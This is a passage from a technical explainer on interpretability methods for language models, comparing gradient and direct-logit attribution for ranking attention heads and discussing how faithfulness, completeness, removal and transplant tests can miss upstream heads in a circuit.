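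Direct logit attribution did better in a larger test at 1,959 decisions between similar codes. For the heads that Saha Roy patched exactly, its scores had a median rank correlation of 0.40 with the exact effects, compared with 0.69 for the gradient estimate. It identified important heads in the last layer but assigned only 0.05 to the mid-layer head L30H11, whose exact effect was 0.27. The gradient estimate had selected most of the tested heads, so the comparison may favour it.

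Non-linearity can make the gradient estimate inaccurate even when no path is missing. L39H12 is in the last layer, so there is no later attention to detach. Its gradient estimate still averaged only 0.19 for these decisions, compared with 0.64 when measured exactly. The remaining sources of error are the final MLP and normalisation.

### Screening heads in translation

Gradients can also help find heads that would improve a model's performance if they behaved differently. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help a model translate words whose meaning depends on earlier sentences. For example, the German word for "it" in "The cup fell. It broke" depends on the gender of the German word for "cup".

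The exact test raises a head's attention from one word to another, such as from the pronoun to "cup", until it reaches 0.99, then measures how often the model prefers the right translation. Testing every head with every relevant pair of words takes thousands of evaluation runs, even for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Maka and colleagues took the gradient of a loss with respect to the attention weights, then ran the exact test only on the combinations with the largest gradients. This reduced the computation by more than 96%.

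The loss compares the probability of the correct word with that of the likeliest wrong alternative:

loss = max(0, margin − P(correct) + P(wrong))

With a margin of 0.2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 give a loss of zero, so an example the model clearly gets right doesn't affect the ranking. Probabilities of 0.25 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.25.

Maka and colleagues used average precision to measure how well different losses ranked the combinations that improved accuracy. Average precision is 1 when all of those combinations come first.

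| Model and test | Log-probability of the correct word | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns | 0.005 | 0.536 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.020 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, French pronouns | 0.012 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.036 | 0.451 |

Log-probability probably gave poor results because a head can score well by making every possible pronoun more likely, whereas accuracy depends only on which pronoun the model ranks highest. The margin loss was the best of the seven losses in five of the seven comparisons.

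Taking the gradient with respect to the attention weights avoids the flat parts of the softmax, much like the correction by Kramár and colleagues. But raising a weight to 0.99 is a large change, and it takes attention away from every other word. Maka and colleagues warn that the effects are non-linear and that adding more attention does not always keep helping, so they kept the exact test. That test removes false positives, but it can't recover a useful head that was not selected because its gradient was too small.

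Maka and colleagues tested the larger EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters, only on the types of word pair that had worked best in the 1.7-billion-parameter version, because a full search would have taken too much computation. The average precision of 0.561 for this model therefore does not show whether the gradient would find heads that the model uses for other relations.

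## Testing the selected heads as a group

The rankings described so far score heads one at a time, but a circuit claim is about a set of heads working together. Researchers therefore also test the whole set, either by ablating everything outside it or by inserting its outputs into another run. A set can pass the insertion test even if it omits the heads that supply its information, so passing it is weak evidence that a ranking by direct effect has found the whole circuit.

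### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria and applied them to the Mary-and-John circuit, which they had found by tracing backwards from the logits. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average, let the heads inside it recompute, and left the MLPs intact. F(C) is the mean logit difference when the circuit is run this way.

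The averages came from sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, which the circuit is supposed to detect on its own.

In the formulas below, "\ K" means that the heads in a set K are ablated as well.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
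- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other circuit heads for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit retained 87% of it.

Completeness is meant to catch redundancy. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. The first is perfectly faithful on its own. But if we ablate the first circuit's heads in both the circuit and the full model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly using the second circuit.

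A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. The incompleteness score was small for random subsets and for whole groups, such as all the name movers. The researchers also built adversarial subsets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the score as large as possible. These scored up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The adversarial subsets mix heads from several groups. One contained two name movers, two induction-type heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

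They also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup name movers, the two harmful heads and the three heads with diffuse attention patterns. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. However, removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, because the model did much better than the naive circuit when the same heads were removed from both. The naive and full circuits did about equally badly when adversarially chosen subsets were removed.

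The table shows minimality scores for some of the heads in the full circuit.

| Head | Other heads removed first | Logit difference before | After removing the head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, duplicate-token | The other two heads of this type | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 5.5, induction | The other three heads of this type | 2.12 | 0.97 | 1.15 |
| 4.11, previous-token | 2.2 | 2.28 | 1.31 | 0.97 |
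| 8.10, S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| 10.0, name mover | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | 0.35 |
| 9.6, name mover | 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 |
| 9.0, backup name mover | Name movers and harmful heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

The four highest scores in the circuit belong to heads that act before the final position and so have no direct effect. No name mover scores above 0.36, probably because the circuit includes their backups. The scores do not rank the heads fairly, because Wang and colleagues chose a different set K for each head.

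Every head passed a threshold of 1% of the original logit difference, but the lowest-scoring ones only just did. Because the threshold applies to the absolute value of the score, a head that lowers the logit difference can also pass. Removing head 9.6 once the other two name movers had been removed raised the logit difference by 0.20.

### Inserted outputs include the work of earlier heads

In the example with heads A, B and C, ranking by direct effect selects B and C. If we remove A but hold B and C at their clean outputs, the logit difference is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.0, or 95% of the original 4.2. This makes A seem almost irrelevant, but B outputs 3 only because A output 1 on the clean run. If we remove A and let B and C recompute, the logit difference falls to 2.2.

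The way we chose the heads nearly guarantees the high score. The logit difference is a sum of direct contributions, so holding the largest ones at their clean values preserves most of the sum. The result doesn't show where those values came from.

The group test on Chinchilla has the same limitation. Lieberum and colleagues took the 45 components with the largest summed direct effects and inserted their outputs from one multiple-choice question into a run on another. They scored the model on the correct answer to the first question. For comparison, they ran the first question normally and scored the model separately against each question's correct answer. With 128 prompts for each correct letter, patching the 45 components recovered most of the model's accuracy and most of the improvement in its loss.

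But the inserted outputs came from a complete run on the first question, so they already include the effects of the earlier components, namely the content gatherers and the MLPs that act at the labels. Restoring the output of a correct letter head therefore restores those effects too, even if the components that produced them are missing from the list.

Lieberum and colleagues claim only to have found the last components of the circuit, and the test is good evidence for that. They also warn that denoising finds only a cross-section of a circuit.

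Wang and colleagues' procedure is harder to pass because the selected heads must compute their outputs from what remains of the model. The table shows it applied to a proposed circuit of B and C, with zero as the replacement value.

| Also removed from both | Circuit of B and C | Whole model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
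| B and C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first row is the faithfulness test, which already shows that something is missing. Removing C widens the gap because C compensated for part of the loss of A. Removing B almost closes the gap because A acts mainly through B. A completeness test can therefore fail to detect a missing head if it removes the heads through which that head acts.

### Removing and transplanting the clinical-coding heads

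Saha Roy tested sets of heads in both ways in the study of diagnosis coding by Qwen3-14B. The prompt listed all 5,651 possible codes. The main tests concerned a code's first letter, which selects its clinical area, or chapter. The measure was the model's margin:

margin = logit of the chosen letter − log(sum of exp(logit) over the other letters)

The measure is the log-odds of the chosen letter against all the alternatives. The study ranked all 1,600 heads once, then tested the same top heads on 100 reasoning traces (called "notes" in the study).

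To test necessity, Saha Roy replaced a set's outputs at the decision with their averages over the note and measured what share of the margin disappeared. To test sufficiency, Saha Roy moved the set's outputs to a point in another patient's note where the model had chosen a different letter. The recovery score is

recovery = (margin with the set − margin in the other note) / (margin with all heads − margin in the other note)

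For example, suppose the original letter has a margin of +6 in its own note and −8 in the other patient's. If transplanting a set of heads raises the second margin to +1, the recovery is 9/14, or 0.64. Transplanting all 1,600 heads along with the current token reproduced the original margin, as it should.

The table gives median results for the chapter decision. A removal score above 1 means that the model no longer preferred the original letter.

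| Heads in the set | Removed: top | Removed: random | Removed: bottom | Restored: top | Restored: random | Restored: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.67 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 | 0.96 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

The top eight heads accounted for 0.62 of the margin in the removal test and 0.67 in the transplant test. They did better than random heads on 95 of the 100 notes in the first test and on all 100 in the second. The transplant test was demanding because the other patient's note typically favoured a different chapter by 8.7 in log-odds, or about 6,000 to 1.

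Removing the bottom 100 heads did almost as much damage as removing the top 100 (1.57 against 1.60), because large bottom sets include heads that affect letters in general. Transplanting the same bottom heads moved the model away from the original letter. Only transplanting separated heads that carry the decision from heads whose removal disrupts it.

The top eight heads for other decisions gave similar results. For later characters of the code, they removed 0.78 of the margin and restored 0.48. For the choice between two similar codes, they removed 0.63 and restored 0.69. The transplant was easier for the similar codes because the margin between them was close to zero on the other note.

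Saha Roy's original gradient screen had left out every route through later attention heads, and these tests did not reveal that fault. They would probably have succeeded either way, because transplanted outputs include whatever earlier heads contributed.

Earlier heads did contribute. To find out when the model settles on a chapter, Saha Roy stopped its reasoning at different points and forced it to name a code. For 36% of chapter decisions, the model could first reliably name the right chapter from the reasoning written since the previous code, typically seven tokens before the letter. A different set of heads, mostly in layers 12 to 23, was responsible, and its top eight included none of the top eight at the letter.

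Saha Roy then ablated 16 heads from each set, only over the 64 tokens ending at that point. Ablating the earlier set reduced the margin in the forced answer by 1.32, while ablating the set found at the letter reduced it by only 0.16. The test at the letter had therefore not identified the heads that made the chapter available earlier.

The model may not need those heads for its final answer, though. With the earlier set ablated and the original text kept up to the code, the margin at the letter fell only 0.23 times as much as it did in the forced answer. The model apparently works out much of the chapter again when it writes the code.

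### Calibrating where nothing is decided

Any ranking of 1,600 heads has a top eight, even if no head matters for the decision. To estimate how much of the ranking came from the procedure itself, Saha Roy chose 20 random positions in the prose of each trace, at least eight tokens from any code, and assigned each a random letter as its supposed answer. The same measurements found significant positive effects for 309 heads and significant negative effects for 282, together more than a third of the model's heads, even though there was no decision to make at these positions.

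The final ranking therefore uses a difference:

calibrated effect = mean effect at real decisions − mean effect at null positions

Suppose one head has an effect of 0.30 at real decisions and 0.28 at null positions, while another has effects of 0.25 and 0.01. The first head ranks higher before calibration, but subtracting the null effects leaves 0.02 for the first and 0.24 for the second. As a check, Saha Roy compared one half of the null positions with the other half and found no significant heads.

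The subtraction works for heads that change the margin in the same direction everywhere. It could fail for a head that only makes the model more confident by widening the differences between letters' scores. Such a head raises the margin of the letter the model scores highest but lowers that of a random letter, which usually scores far lower. If these effects were +0.3 and −0.2, the subtraction would give the head a calibrated effect of 0.5. The transplant test offers some protection because such a head should strengthen whichever letter the other patient's note supports.

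### Ranking by attribution, then patching in both directions

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ranked heads by direct effect and also tested whole sets of them. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 copies of the letters B and C, followed by 50 copies of A and a fixed cue. They measured the model's preference between two answers, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They wanted to explain Δ, the change in the logit difference when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150.

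They ranked heads by how much their direct logit attribution changed between the two counts and kept the top 192 of the model's 384 heads. Tests of single heads reduced these to 48. A search then added up to 12 heads one at a time, evaluating each candidate together with the heads already chosen. Two scores guided the search:

removal = 1 − |Δ after zeroing the set| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

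Γ is the change in logit difference when the selected heads' outputs are replaced with their averages from the other count. Li and colleagues patched from 150 Bs to 50 and from 50 to 150, then averaged the two recovery scores. If Δ is 2 and Γ is 2.5, recovery is 0.75, because overshooting Δ lowers the score.

They use both scores because each can mislead. Zeroing heads can remove an effect by disrupting the model, and patching can reproduce an effect that other heads would have preserved anyway.

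The selected sets had removal scores of 0.66 to 0.92 and recovery scores of 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the order of the letters. Random heads from the same layers had removal scores of 0.07 or less. The table compares the search with two simpler ways of choosing the same number of heads. Each score in the table is the sum of removal and recovery, so the maximum is 2. The attribution column is the paper's "sensitivity-only" baseline, which appears to use only the attribution ranking.

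| Order of letters | Heads | Joint search | Attribution | Single-head patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 1.414 | 1.352 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1.830 | 1.765 | 1.695 |
| Random | About 7 | 1.689 | 1.611 | 1.520 |

Heads chosen by direct attribution did slightly better as a group than heads chosen by patching, but the comparison favoured attribution in several ways. All the interventions were at the final position, where heads can write the answer directly. The patching ranking covered only the 192 heads that attribution had selected, and used patches in only one direction. It also scored each head separately, so its top heads could have included several that did the same job.

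A result that Li and colleagues prove helps to explain why heads chosen by attribution can pass such tests. Let F be the sum of the selected heads' changes in direct attribution. If F predicts the effects of zeroing and patching to within ε, the average of removal and recovery lies within ε/|Δ| of

1 − |Δ − F| / |Δ|

For example, if Δ = 2, F = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the average score must be between 0.85 and 0.95. Under this assumption, a set passes whenever its direct contributions add up to nearly the whole effect, regardless of which earlier heads determined them. Li and colleagues therefore caution that recovery within the full model does not prove that the selected heads form a sufficient subnetwork.

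### Controls that would expose missing indirect heads

The most informative change to these tests is to ablate everything outside the selected set while the selected heads recompute. For Chinchilla, this would mean ablating the other 5,155 components and letting the 45 respond to what remained. A large loss would show that the 45 depend on components outside the list, but not which ones. Removing so much at once could also damage the model in ways unrelated to the circuit.

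Ablating smaller upstream sets narrows the search. A researcher can ablate a group of early heads and measure the damage, then repeat the test with the selected heads frozen at their clean outputs. If freezing reduces the damage, the early group acts through the selected heads, as A does through B. Ablating random upstream sets with the same number of heads in each layer would show how much damage to expect from any early ablation.

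Patching in both directions helps only if the researcher applies it to upstream candidates. In the earlier AND and OR examples, patching the later head R succeeds in both directions, so the result does not reveal P and Q, the two heads whose outputs R reads. Finding P and Q one at a time can require both directions, but patching them together reveals them in either direction.

Testing a set on new inputs can show whether it depends too closely on the prompts used to select it. Li and colleagues kept their sets fixed and tested them on three new pairs of counts, where average removal was 0.61 to 0.84 and average recovery was 0.69 to 0.87. Sets of eight heads chosen with one letter order transferred less reliably to another, with recovery ranging from 0.89 down to −0.84, where a negative value means that patching did worse than not patching at all.

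They also selected heads using only symbolic prompts, then tested them on written reports, where the task was to determine whether more reports supported one state than another. Zeroing eight of these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. Saha Roy similarly found that heads ranked on one set of legal documents or programming tasks restored more of the model's choices on new examples than random heads did.

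These results are evidence that the selected heads matter on new inputs, but a transplant on those inputs would still hide missing upstream heads, because the inserted values would still come from the full model. New inputs are better used to test a prediction that depends on the indirect heads. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the model would do worse if both names were repeated, because its circuit relies on detecting the duplicated name. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23% of cases instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so in only 0.4% of cases.

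Someone who knew only which heads were name movers would have no reason to expect this failure, since "Mary" is still available to copy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their original analysis had not covered. The test therefore supports the role of duplicate detection but doesn't show that the circuit explains everything the model does with the new sentences.
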